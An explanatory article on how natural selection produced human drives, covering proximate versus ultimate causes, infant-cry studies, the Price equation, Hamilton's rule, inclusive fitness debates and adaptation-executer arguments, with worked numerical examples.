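# The evolutionary origins of human values: how natural selection on genes produced drives for status, justice and beauty

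## Two kinds of explanation for what people want

Researchers who study the evolution of human values try to explain how natural selection, a process that spreads some genes at the expense of others, produced a species whose members care about rank, fair treatment, beauty, their children and much else. Charles Darwin took up the question in the nineteenth century, and biologists, psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have worked on it since. Their work depends on distinguishing two kinds of explanation, one of what happens in a person who wants something and the other of how humans came to want it.

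A parent asked why they comforted a crying baby will talk about feelings: the crying was hard to listen to, the baby was upset, they love the baby. A biologist could answer that, for about as long as there have been mammals, young whose cries brought help have tended to survive, and adults who came have tended to leave more descendants. Both answers can be correct, and a full account of the behaviour needs both.

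People also comfort crying babies outside modern nurseries. Over 26 months between 1969 and 1975, the anthropologist Melvin Konner watched infants among the !Kung San of Botswana, who still lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and recorded in five-second blocks what each baby and the people around it did. Kruger and Konner (2010), in *Who Responds to Crying?*, analysed 58.5 hours of these records, covering 29 infants, and counted 177 bouts of crying. Someone responded to 155 of them, or 88%, and the other 22 lasted about nine seconds on average. Comforting by voice or touch was five times as common as nursing or distracting the baby. Mothers alone responded to 46% of the bouts and other people alone to 28%, but the mother responded to every bout that lasted half a minute or more. The sample is small, and Konner began each session with the mother within ten feet, which may inflate her share.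 Mothers elsewhere behave similarly. Bornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, studied 684 new mothers in 11 countries, and the most common response, according to the University of Trento, was to lift the baby, hold it and talk to it soothingly.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Mayr (1961), a Harvard zoologist, gave the two kinds of explanation their standard names in the essay *Cause and Effect in Biology*. He asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August, and listed four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. It has a genetic constitution, lacking in the screech owl nesting next to it, that makes it respond to certain signals. The days had become short enough to make it ready to migrate. A mass of cold air came through that day. Mayr called the short days and the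 cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, proximate causes, and he called the lack of food in winter and the genetic constitution ultimate causes.

A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour in the individual, including whatever the individual wants. An ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured that mechanism in the past. "Ultimate" refers only to this longer history and does not imply that the proximate explanation is less real. Mayr illustrated the confusion between the two with the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb countered with the discovery that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes their legs grow at any age, even when they are too young to live on land. This discovery explains how the legs grow, but not why the ancestors of frogs came to have a gland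 with that effect. Similarly, finding that a brain region becomes active when a parent hears crying does not contradict an account of why selection favoured parental care.

### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), divided the two kinds of explanation into four questions about any behaviour: how it works, how it develops in the individual, what it evolved from, and what it contributes to survival and reproduction. The first two questions are proximate and the last two are ultimate.

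The mechanism that makes adults respond to infant cries acts quickly. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct*, which recorded the brain's magnetic fields, found that adults' brains responded differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, even in people who were not parents. The sound is also unpleasant. *Parental perceptions and experiences of infant crying* reviews interviews in which parents described worry, distress and exhaustion, and sometimes anger at the baby. Why this reaction leads adults to help is less settled. They may want relief from the noise or may feel for the child, and *An fNIRS Investigation of Masculinity, Femininity, and Sex on Nonparents' Empathic Response* allows for both explanations.

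People learn to respond to a baby's cry partly through practice. *The significance of an infant's cry* notes that new parents struggle to tell what a cry means, while experienced carers draw on what they have heard before. Bornstein and colleagues found that the brains of inexperienced non-mothers responded differently from those of mothers, though that comparison rested on only 12 Italian women. Custom matters too. Kruger and Konner cite a comparison in which Ngandu farmers left crying or fussing unanswered three times as often as neighbouring Aka foragers. Genes can still influence a response that depends on practice and custom. Mayr contrasted the young cowbird, which grows up in another species' nest and then seeks out cowbirds without ever having seen one, with the gosling, which follows the first moving thing it meets. Genes can specify a response closely, or little more than a capacity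 to acquire one. Comforting a baby seems to draw on both kinds of genetic influence.

Kruger and Konner estimate that the infant distress call is perhaps 200 million years old. In *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant distress vocalizations of diverse mammalian species*, Lingle and Riede (2014) describe playing recorded cries to mule deer and white-tailed deer on a cattle ranch in Alberta. The University of Winnipeg reported that mothers walked towards the speaker when it played the cries of infant marmots, seals, cats, bats and humans, if the pitch was within the range they respond to in their own young. This may reflect shared descent, or small animals with short vocal cords may simply make similar noises, so the experiment alone cannot date the response.

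A baby's cry serves to bring an adult close, and the adult provides food, warmth and protection. On this account, parents find crying hard to ignore because, in the past, parents who ignored it lost more children. The claim is about averages. Babies sometimes cry without needing care, and Bornstein warned in a 2017 CNN interview that crying drives some adults to neglect or abuse.

Function differs a little from the other three questions. The safety that a baby gains tomorrow cannot cause a parent to pick it up today, though the safety of earlier babies, generations ago, could have helped cause it. Bergman and Beehner (2021), as summarised in Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, therefore propose treating mechanism, development and evolutionary history as causes on three time scales, and function as their consequence.

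Some biologists object that Mayr's scheme treats causation as running one way, from selection to genes to behaviour. Development and behaviour also alter what selection favours, a feedback called reciprocal causation. A peahen's preference is part of the proximate explanation of how she picks a mate, and it is also part of the reason showy tails spread among peacocks. Crying may well have a similar history, since clear cries benefit infants more when adults listen, and listening benefits adults more when cries are informative. Laland and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, judged that Mayr's account had both helped and hindered current debates. Konner (2021) replied that standard evolutionary theory had included reciprocal causation all along and needs no revision. On either view, how a trait works and why selection favoured it remain separate questions, but the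 objection adds that a want in one animal can be part of the ultimate explanation of a trait in another.

### The vocabulary of selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that passes from parent to offspring and influences how the body, including the brain, develops. Genes come in variants, which arise through copying errors unrelated to what the organism needs. When the carriers of one variant leave more offspring because of its effects, that variant becomes more common. This is natural selection, and even a small difference in the number of offspring can make a rare variant common. Suppose a variant makes parents slightly more attentive, and its carriers raise 102 children for every 100 that other parents raise. In the simplest model, where each child inherits its variant from only one parent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 2% a generation. A variant that starts in 1% of the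 population then reaches half of it in about 230 generations, or a little under 6,000 years.

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a gene's bearers, to later generations. The word "expected" allows for luck, so a healthy, careful parent killed by lightning still had high fitness. Biologists also count effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, and call this inclusive fitness. It is relevant to the !Kung helpers, most of whom were kin of the baby.

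An adaptation is an inherited trait that exists because its effects increased fitness in past environments. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour for itself but that accompanies one it did favour. Deer probably show both. Running to a fawn in distress is very likely an adaptation. Approaching a loudspeaker that plays a bat pup's cries is probably a by-product. It did not help any deer's ancestors, and it happens because the response to fawns is triggered by a range of pitches that includes the cries of some other species' infants.

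The ancestral environment of an adaptation is the set of recurring past conditions under which selection favoured it. Its place and date vary by adaptation. For the response to crying, it may reach back to the first mammals, while for anything that depends on language it is far more recent. Anthropologists study foragers because people lived by foraging for most of human history, but forager societies differ. Kruger and Konner treat the !Kung as one example among several, and note that among the Efe of the Central African forest, infants had about half of their social and physical contact with people other than their mothers.

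A drive, such as hunger or the wish for respect, is a lasting motivation that makes some states attractive or aversive in themselves. A parent's concern for a child is also a drive, because the parent wants the child to be safe and need not want this for the sake of anything else.

### Selfish genes and sincere motives

Natural selection can produce sincere love, although the title of the zoologist Richard Dawkins's 1976 book, *The Selfish Gene*, has encouraged the idea that people must be selfish underneath. "Selfish" is a metaphor here, meaning that a gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it. Genes have no motives, and selection acts on people's motives through what those motives lead them to do. Suppose one parent gets up at night for a child out of love, and another gets up after working out what a surviving child would add to the family line. If both get up equally often,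 neither motive has an advantage. If the second parent sometimes miscalculates and goes back to sleep, genes that incline parents to love will spread at the expense of genes that incline them to calculate.

The philosopher David Buller traced the confusion to the phrase "in order to". When someone goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, a thought of ice cream is one cause of the trip. When a biologist writes that a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into heat, the biologist means that killing cubs had this effect among ancestral lions and so helped them reproduce. The lion need not have any such thought. If the two senses are confused, a parent seems to soothe the baby in order to pass on genes, with that aim hidden in the unconscious. In *Response to Buller*, which reprints Buller's essay with a running commentary, Hagen accepts that such inferences are wrong and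 says that prominent evolutionists have drawn them, apparently including W. D. Hamilton, who founded the theory of inclusive fitness. Hagen denies that most evolutionary psychologists do so.

Buller and Hagen still disagree about how far common sense can explain motives. Buller holds that people's motives are what they ordinarily seem to be, while Hagen points out that people cannot discover much of what lies behind a feeling by introspection. Someone who finds a face attractive may be responding to its symmetry without knowing it, just as a parent may be unaware that pitch makes one cry sound more urgent than another. The hidden process in such cases is a computation, not a secret wish to reproduce. The ultimate explanation also does not settle whether a motive is generous. A parent who only wants quiet and a parent who wants the baby to feel better may both pick the baby up, and selection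 could have favoured either motive. To tell the motives apart, one has to study the parents, for instance by finding out whether earplugs would satisfy them.

The opposite error is to assume that selection favoured an action for the same reason a person does it. At three in the morning a parent may want silence above all, but silence is not the function of parental care. Walking out of earshot would also have brought silence, and babies whose parents did that would have fared badly. Parents also want their children to play the cello or keep the faith. That doesn't show that selection favoured cello playing. Mayr was firm that individuals act with purpose because an inherited programme, often open to learning, guides them, while natural selection has no purpose.

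People can even want things that work against reproduction. Buller discusses a cross-cultural study of infanticide by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who argued that parents almost always killed in circumstances where the death raised their own fitness, for example when the infant was not viable. The one clear exception came from the Yanomamö of the Amazon, whose taboo forbids a woman to have sex from the time her pregnancy is discovered until the child is weaned. Some young couples killed the infant to end the wait. Buller finds no paradox in this, because people want sex as an end in itself, whatever its usual consequences. Hagen replies that this doesn't explain why the desire for sex overrode the parental drive, when evolutionary theory would seem to predict the opposite.

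Natural selection acts only on differences in how many copies genes leave. Yet people will give up a promotion over a point of justice, tend a garden for decades, or crave the respect of strangers they will never meet again, often without thinking about descendants. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executers, which run inherited mechanisms and do not aim at fitness. That description does not explain why selection produced these particular concerns, why they are so varied, or why people so often pursue them without regard to leaving copies of their genes.

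## What natural selection favours: genes, relatives and inclusive fitness

Natural selection can favour an act that leaves the actor with fewer offspring, as long as the act helps enough other carriers of the same gene variant. To work out when this happens, biologists count copies of the variant from one generation to the next and set aside for now what the animals want.

### The Price equation

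In 1970 the American geneticist George Price published an equation that splits the change in a variant's frequency into two parts, one due to differences in reproduction and one due to imperfect inheritance:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

The symbol p is an individual's score for the variant, in the simplest case 1 for a carrier and 0 for a non-carrier, and w is the number of offspring the individual actually leaves. A bar marks an average over all the parents, so w̄ is their average number of offspring and p̄ is the share of them that carry the variant. Δ means change, so Δp̄ is the carriers' share among the offspring minus their share among the parents. Cov(w, p), the covariance, is the average of w times p minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers. The last term, E(wΔp), covers inheritance. For each parent, wΔp is the average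 score of its offspring minus its own score, multiplied by its number of offspring, and E(wΔp) is the average of this quantity over all parents.

In a population of four animals that reproduce without sex, two carry the variant. Each carrier leaves three offspring and each non-carrier leaves one, so w̄ is 2 and p̄ is 0.5. The average of w times p is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5, and subtracting 2 × 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.5. If every offspring matches its parent, the last term is zero, and dividing 0.5 by w̄ gives Δp̄ = 0.25. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, because six of the eight, or 75%, are carriers. If one of those six loses the variant through a copying error, the average p among its parent's offspring is 2/3 instead of 1. The last term becomes 3 × (−1/3)/4 = −0.25, and the variant's frequency rises by only 0.125, to five in eight.

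Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, calls the equation a kind of accounting identity. It holds for any two successive generations, whether the carriers did well because of the variant or by chance, such as when a storm missed them. Explaining the change also requires knowing how the variant affects reproduction.

### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton supplied such an account for social behaviour in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a variant that makes its carriers help others if

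rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is not the share of all their DNA that two individuals have in common. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, express it as a difference between two probabilities: the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner is one. Between strangers who meet at random the difference is zero, however common the variant is. Through common descent it is 0.5 between full siblings and 0.125 between first cousins.

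Suppose that helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. For a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so selection favours helping. For a cousin, rb is only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, so selection opposes it. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) repeats a quip credited to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, "I would lay down my life for two brothers or eight cousins", although strictly, saving two brothers would only break even.

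The extra copies arise because helpers are more likely than non-helpers to have helpful partners. In the simple model that Okasha and Martens use, every individual has one partner and either helps or does not. Suppose that everyone starts with one offspring, and that helping leaves the helper with one fewer and its partner with three more. If half the population are helpers and partners are related by 0.5, a helper has a 75% chance of a helpful partner and a non-helper has a 25% chance. Helpers then average 1 − 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, non-helpers average 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, and helpers grow from 50% to about 56% of the population in a generation. Each helper has fewer offspring because it helps, but the extra help that helpers receive more than makes up for this. If partners are related by only 0.125, helpers average 1.69 offspring and non-helpers 2.31, so the helpers' share falls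 to 42%.

That calculation assigns offspring to their parents, even when a partner's help made those offspring possible. Inclusive fitness assigns offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused them, with relatives' offspring weighted by r. The two methods usually give the same prediction about which behaviour will spread, and Birch and Okasha treat them as two views of the same process. They also report ample evidence from microbes, insects and vertebrates that costly help goes disproportionately to relatives. When r is zero, the rule is met only if the cost is negative, so helping an unrelated partner has to benefit the helper over its lifetime, for instance because the partner returns the favour.

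### From the rule to a drive

Animals cannot inspect each other's genes, so a gene variant can only make helping depend on cues the animal can detect, such as where another animal lives, how it smells or how long the two have known each other.

Suppose an allele (a gene variant) makes young birds feed whoever shares their nest, again at a cost of 1 for a benefit of 3. If 80% of nest-mates are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, average relatedness is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so rb is 1.2 and the allele spreads. If only 60% are full siblings, average relatedness is 0.3, so rb is 0.9 and the allele does not spread. The allele spreads only when more than two-thirds of nest-mates are full siblings.

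At 80%, one feeding in five goes to a stranger's chick, but selection still favours the allele. A rival allele that made birds feed only true siblings would do better, with a net gain of 0.4 per nest-mate instead of 0.2. But that allele would first have to arise, and its gain would have to outweigh the losses from telling siblings from strangers, including any siblings left hungry by mistake. Until then, the birds have a drive to feed nest-mates. They don't need any idea of kinship, and a stranger's chick satisfies the drive as well as a sibling does, much as a bat pup's recorded cries were enough to bring deer mothers to a loudspeaker. People also have to pick out their siblings by cues.

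Grafen's mathematics allows for this by sorting recipients into roles, such as neighbour or fellow group member, without assuming that the actor can tell apart individuals in the same role. The relevant relatedness is therefore an average over everyone who triggers the behaviour, and it depends on the time and place. If the share of siblings in nests dropped from 80% to 60%, the birds would go on feeding their nest-mates as readily as before until selection had made the allele rarer, which could take many generations.

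### Whether individuals maximise inclusive fitness

If selection favours behaviour that raises inclusive fitness, one might expect animals to behave as though they were trying to maximise it. A sterile worker ant can behave this way even if all it wants is to feed the queen's larvae. Field biologists have long relied on this idea, but theorists disagree about when it is true.

Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness counts only the effects an individual itself has, and excludes any help or harm it receives from its neighbours. Grafen proved a link between this quantity and the genetics of a population. In Grafen's model, selection always shifts gene frequencies towards higher inclusive fitness, and if no available mutation can spread, every individual acts in the way that maximises it. West and Gardner, in *Adaptation and inclusive fitness* (2013), argue from this that inclusive fitness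 is what organisms should appear designed to maximise, not just a bookkeeping method, and that its critics have offered no equally good alternative.

Grafen's proof depends on two assumptions about how behaviour affects offspring. Additivity means that the effects of different individuals on an organism's offspring add up. Actor's control means that the size of an effect depends only on the individual who causes it. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, gives an example that violates actor's control. An animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to the predator, so it gains less from the alarm calls of others. The value of a call therefore depends partly on whether the listener has also called, and not only on the caller. Grafen concedes that additivity is not generally realistic, and Levin and Grafen, in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding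 organismal design*, accept that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are strictly non-additive.

Okasha and Martens made the problem precise by adding an amount d to each partner's payoff when both of them help. In an example with r still at 0.5, b at 3 and c at 1, d is −0.4 because two helpers partly duplicate each other's work. When everyone helps, each individual gains 3 − 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. If one stopped helping, it would gain 3 and its partner would get −1. Okasha and Martens take inclusive fitness to be an individual's own payoff plus r times its partner's. This sum is 2.4 for helping and 2.5 for stopping, so an animal that maximised it would stop. Yet an allele for stopping would die out, because half its carriers would have a partner who had also stopped, and carriers overall would average 1.5 against the helpers' 1.6. The sum leaves out the likelihood that a relative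 carries the same allele and does the same thing. Okasha and Martens found a different quantity that animals in this model do appear to maximise, but they leave open whether this holds in more complicated models.

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, replied that this sum was not Hamilton's quantity, since it counts the partner's whole payoff and not just the part the actor caused. Correcting this would not change the choice in the example, but their other amendment, which lets animals help on any fraction of occasions, would. A mutant that refuses once in a hundred times will rarely refuse on the same occasion as its relative, so the interaction between their refusals has almost no effect. Selection would then move the population from constant helping to helping about five times in six, where no individual could raise its inclusive fitness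 by helping more or less. Whether animals end up maximising inclusive fitness thus depends partly on which mutations occur.

*When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2019) reached a similar conclusion for populations that contain different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. Some form of inclusive fitness is maximised whenever no mutant can invade. In general, though, that quantity describes the average carrier of an allele, and it depends on how earlier generations distributed the carriers among groups and classes, which no individual controls. Individuals appear to maximise their own inclusive fitness only if selection is weak enough for this history to be ignored and the population is close to a state that no mutant can invade. Lehmann and Rousset defend the approximation by comparing it to Newtonian mechanics, which is also approximate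 but was accurate enough to land people on the Moon.

There is some reason to think weak selection is common for complex traits. Birch recalls an argument by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, who compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. A tiny random turn of the knob has about an even chance of improving the focus, while a large turn will probably overshoot. If complex adaptations accumulate through small changes, inclusive fitness is the right standard for judging whether each change is an improvement. Birch does not infer that animals reach the optimum, since an unstable environment, chance or genetic constraints can stall the process. This limited claim seems the safest to apply to human drives. Inclusive fitness helps explain the direction in which selection changed a drive, but the drive may not now produce the best possible behaviour.

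### One rule or many

Non-additive effects also caused a long dispute over Hamilton's rule. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that the rule "almost never holds", and 137 researchers signed a rebuttal. According to Birch and Okasha, the two sides meant different things by cost and benefit. The critics meant fixed payoffs, like the 1 and 3 in the examples above, while many defenders meant slopes from a linear regression, the best straight-line fit of offspring numbers to the genes of individuals and their partners. If b and c are these slopes, the rule always gives the right direction of change.

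However, the slopes can be hard to interpret. In the example with d = −0.4, the best-fitting cost is about 1.1 when helpers are rare and nearly 1.3 when almost everyone helps, even though each act has the same consequences in both cases. Birch compares the regression version to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes. That statement is true, but anyone with enough information to apply it already knows who won. Birch still values the regression version for sorting explanations by whether they rely on benefits to the actor or to its relatives.

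van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, showed that the regression method does not yield one rule. It yields a whole family, one for each model of how behaviour affects fitness, and the simpler rules are special cases of the richer ones. If a trait affects only its carrier, selection favours it when c is negative. If a partner's trait adds a fixed benefit, the result is rb > c. If the effect also depends on whether both partners have the trait, the rule needs another term:

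r₀,₁b₀,₁ + r₁,₁b₁,₁ > c

Here r₀,₁ and b₀,₁ are the ordinary relatedness and benefit, b₁,₁ is the extra effect when both partners help (d in the example), and r₁,₁ equals r + (1 − r)p̄. When half the population helps, the left side is 0.5 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.2. This exceeds the cost of 1, so helping spreads.

All three rules always give the right direction of change, even when a rule is too simple for the behaviour, because the regression includes the effects of whatever the rule leaves out in its estimates of costs and benefits. Being general and correct is therefore no reason to prefer rb > c. Van Veelen would choose the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes, and would use ordinary statistical tests to find it in field data.

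In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen claims to have settled the debate. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* praised the analysis, but one doubted that field biologists could estimate all the extra terms and noted that David Queller had proposed such terms as early as 1985. Allen, in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that the new rules, like the old regression, can't predict a change and can only describe one the researcher already knows.

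The largest remaining disagreement is about evidence. Van Veelen considers it meaningless to test whether the regression version holds, since it cannot fail, and so dismisses all 12 tests covered in a 2014 review by Andrew Bourke. Van Veelen's earlier paper, *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), found that the rule can fail if one defines costs and benefits by asking what would have happened had the individual acted differently. Bourke's review found only a weak tendency for rb to exceed c, but Lehmann and Rousset argue that this does not count against kin selection, because the difference should be close to zero in a population near equilibrium. The more common kind of test, of whether help increases with relatedness, is mostly unaffected by this dispute, and its result matters most for the origin of human drives.

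### Genes at odds within one body

So far, each pair of individuals has had a single value of r, but r can differ between genes in the same body. If a mother has two children by different fathers, a gene that one child inherited from her has a one in two chance of being in the other child too, so its r is 0.5. For a gene that the child inherited from the father, r is zero. Most genes act the same way whichever parent they came from, and for them r is the average, 0.25.

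Some genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, a phenomenon called genomic imprinting. Whether selection favours a child helping the half-sibling therefore depends on the gene. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, selection on genes that are active only when they come from the mother favours helping, because rb is 1.5. Selection opposes helping through genes that are active only when they come from the father, for which rb is zero, and through genes that act the same way whichever parent they come from, for which rb is 0.75.

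Relatedness also varies from gene to gene between full siblings. Grafen points out that a gene on a girl's X chromosome has a relatedness of 3/4 to her full sister and 1/4 to her full brother, while a gene on a boy's Y chromosome has a relatedness of 1 to his full brother and zero to his full sister. Hamilton imagined a more extreme case, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help anyone else who has the mark. Richard Dawkins later named this the green beard. Between unrelated carriers, r is 1 at that gene but zero almost everywhere else in the genome, so selection on the rest of the genome favours any mutation that stops the helping.

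An animal can still function as a whole despite such conflicts. Complicated organs and behaviour take many genes to build, and Grafen expects the largest group of genes with the same relatednesses to prevail. In humans, this group is the genes on the non-sex chromosomes. Common descent gives most of them the same r towards a given relative. According to *Adaptation and inclusive fitness*, this is why kinship can support complex adaptations when a green beard cannot. Imprinted genes are an exception within the majority, and the conflict is greatest over an individual's closest relatives. Grafen expects these conflicts to be serious and lasting because the differences in relatedness stay the same across generations.

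## Why selection produces many drives instead of a desire for fitness

Hamilton's rule predicts which acts will spread, and an animal can follow it without any idea of kinship or offspring. People can plan decades ahead, yet they want food, sex, respect and the safety of particular children rather than inclusive fitness. A brain that wanted fitness and worked out how to get it might seem the most direct way to produce the acts that spread, but around 1990 Tooby, Cosmides and the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that selection could not have built one. Economists later asked whether such a brain, if it were possible, would leave the most descendants. Their answer depends on how much the individual knows.

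### Adaptation-executers

An organism receives its genes at conception, and selection shaped them without any information about what that organism would later encounter. Selection in the present changes the genes of later generations, but it cannot adjust the behaviour of anyone now alive. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, conclude that when people behave in ways that raise their fitness, they do so because past selection built a suitable mechanism and the present still resembles the past in the respects that matter to that mechanism.

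Tooby and Cosmides take their example from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and later showed little sexual interest in each other. They attribute this to a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who were close companions in their first years. Among foragers, such companions were often siblings, so the mechanism would have prevented inbreeding. On a kibbutz, it made people avoid suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that people maximise their fitness would look for a hidden benefit in this avoidance, and Tooby and Cosmides think the researcher could always find one by adding enough assumptions.

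An individual also cannot observe how its choices affect its fitness. To choose between two foods on this basis, it would have to know how many descendants it would have after eating each one, including the one it did not eat. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, cite nausea in early pregnancy, which the biologist Margie Profet interprets as a defence of the embryo against toxins in plants. No woman could have enough pregnancies to learn which bitter tastes are linked to harm to an embryo. But if women who felt sick at those tastes had more surviving children over thousands of generations, selection could make the tastes cause nausea, although nobody ever noticed their link to harm.

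What counts as success also differs from one task to the next. The features that make a food nutritious are not the ones that make a person a good mate or a stretch of savannah a good place to live. Good choices in all these areas raise fitness, but that is the one thing they have in common, and the individual cannot observe it. Tooby and Cosmides infer that the brain needs a separate inborn standard of success for each kind of task. Psychologists dispute how many specialised mechanisms this requires, but the argument depends only on there being several standards.

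Even an animal that knew its goal would have too many options to compare. If it could do any of 100 things each minute, it would have 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. Drives divide this problem into shorter ones, so a thirsty animal can look for water without working out how drinking will affect its distant descendants. The animal must then weigh its drives against each other, because a waterhole may also attract predators. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that preferences serve this purpose. He describes them as inner states, often unconscious, that represent how much an option is worth and let an animal use its time and energy efficiently when the demands and benefits of its options keep changing. Spurrett has rats and insects in mind more than people, and concedes that no known animal ranks all its options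 consistently.

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the term adaptation-executer with a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. In their view, it is better to ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the ancestral environment. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness.

### Whether a brain could have fitness as its goal

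Tooby and Cosmides also make the stronger claim that a goal such as "maximise your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". Symons agrees in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), and compares a brain with only this rule to a chess program whose only instruction is "win".

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because anyone who has read a definition of inclusive fitness can resolve to maximise it. But this resolution does not tell them what to eat or whom to trust, so they would have to fall back on their knowledge and existing drives. Similarly, traditional chess programs contain a definition of winning, but for most of a game they cannot foresee a win, so they also score positions by features such as the number of pieces left. AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play superbly without any such scoring rules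 from its programmers, using only the rules of chess and the results of games against itself. It could do this because it played tens of millions of games and could keep playing after every loss. An animal that tried to learn this way from its own reproductive success would have only one life in which to do it.

A goal of maximising fitness would also be ambiguous. As the previous section explained, genes in the same body can have different relatedness to the same relative, so Tooby and Cosmides note that no single course of action is best for all of an individual's genes. A brain built to maximise fitness would need a way to settle whose fitness counted and by how much.

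People do not seem to desire reproductive fitness itself. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more, because they know of couples much like themselves, with ordinary incomes, who have very large families. Few envy these couples enough to copy them.

### The case for maximising

Other evolutionary researchers thought that maximising fitness described human behaviour better than this suggests. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar wrote in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species could result from applying one rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances. The biologist Richard Alexander accepted that culture does not follow the interests of genes precisely, but thought that it had historically followed them much more closely than people imagined.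 Neither view requires a conscious aim. According to Symons, researchers in this tradition firmly denied that people consciously try to maximise their fitness, arguing that they do it better without being aware of it.

The anthropologist Paul Turke proposed that consciousness evolved because it lets people imagine social situations in advance, using information from more specialised parts of the mind, and so helps them deal with the new conditions that culture keeps creating. This is a serious reply to the argument from timing, because selection may have given people the ability to anticipate conditions that did not exist when that ability evolved.

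Tooby and Cosmides answer that planning also depends on the past, because people have to sort each new situation into inherited categories before they can respond to it. Their view has further support, since imagining two possible futures does not by itself give someone a reason to prefer one. A planner who prefers the future with more friends and less pain is using foresight to satisfy ordinary drives. Turke's proposal can explain how people pursue their goals in unfamiliar surroundings, but not what those goals are.

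Field studies have not settled the matter. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook compared Tibetan men who shared a wife with those who did not, and concluded that such marriages raise fitness in some conditions. Symons objects that those conditions included landlords, taxes, monasteries and inherited estates, which are too recent for selection to have shaped a response to them. That is a good objection to calling the marriages an adaptation. But if people regularly found fitness-raising solutions to such new problems, a flexible general ability would be an obvious candidate to explain it.

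Researchers did not divide neatly into two camps. William Irons co-edited a 1979 collection of research on whether human behaviour raises fitness, yet Tooby and Cosmides cite him in support of their doubts about a fitness goal. They describe Alexander's and Turke's views as somewhat contrary.

A more conciliatory reply is that "executing" and "maximising" describe one system at two levels. A chess program only executes instructions, but an opponent predicts its moves best by assuming that it is trying to win. Biologists likewise predict how long an animal will stay at a patch of food by working out which departure time would benefit it most. Tooby and Cosmides accept such reasoning as a useful heuristic, as long as nobody mistakes it for a fact about the animal.

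The two descriptions make the same predictions only while conditions stay as they were. Kibbutz members avoided their childhood companions as partners, as they should have if they were executing a mechanism that responds to early companionship. If they had been maximising their fitness, they should have found those companions as eligible as anyone else. A defender of maximising can consistently say that people maximise the fitness they would have had in the ancestral environment, but the only way to learn what that predicts for kibbutzim is to find out which mechanism people inherited and what triggers it.

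### What an imperfectly informed individual should want

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) assume that an individual can want to reproduce, and ask whether selection would give it other desires too.

In their model, an individual accepts or rejects a single opportunity, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds if it then survives long enough to reproduce, and fails otherwise. The probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both vary from one occasion to the next, because getting food is sometimes dangerous and so is going hungry. The individual does not know p or q, but estimates each from an imperfect signal. δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, and Δ is the true difference, p − q.

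Success gives the individual a utility of x and failure gives it zero. The act of accepting gives it a further utility of y, whatever happens next. Since only the ratio of x to y affects decisions, Samuelson and Swinkels set x to 1. Accepting then has an expected utility of y plus the estimate of p, and rejecting has an expected utility equal to the estimate of q. The individual therefore follows a simple rule:

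accept if y + δ > 0

An individual with y = 0 wants only to reproduce, and eats when it believes that eating will help. An individual with y = 0.2 also likes food for its own sake. It will eat even when it expects eating to lower its chance of success, as long as the expected loss is less than 20 percentage points.

Selection favours the value of y that leads to the most successes. A small increase in y makes a difference only when the individual is almost undecided, which happens when δ is close to −y. In those cases, it changes a rejection into an acceptance. If accepting really does improve the chance of success in such cases, on average, then a higher y is better, and if accepting reduces the chance, a lower y is better. At the best value, the average true difference in the undecided cases is zero:

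E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

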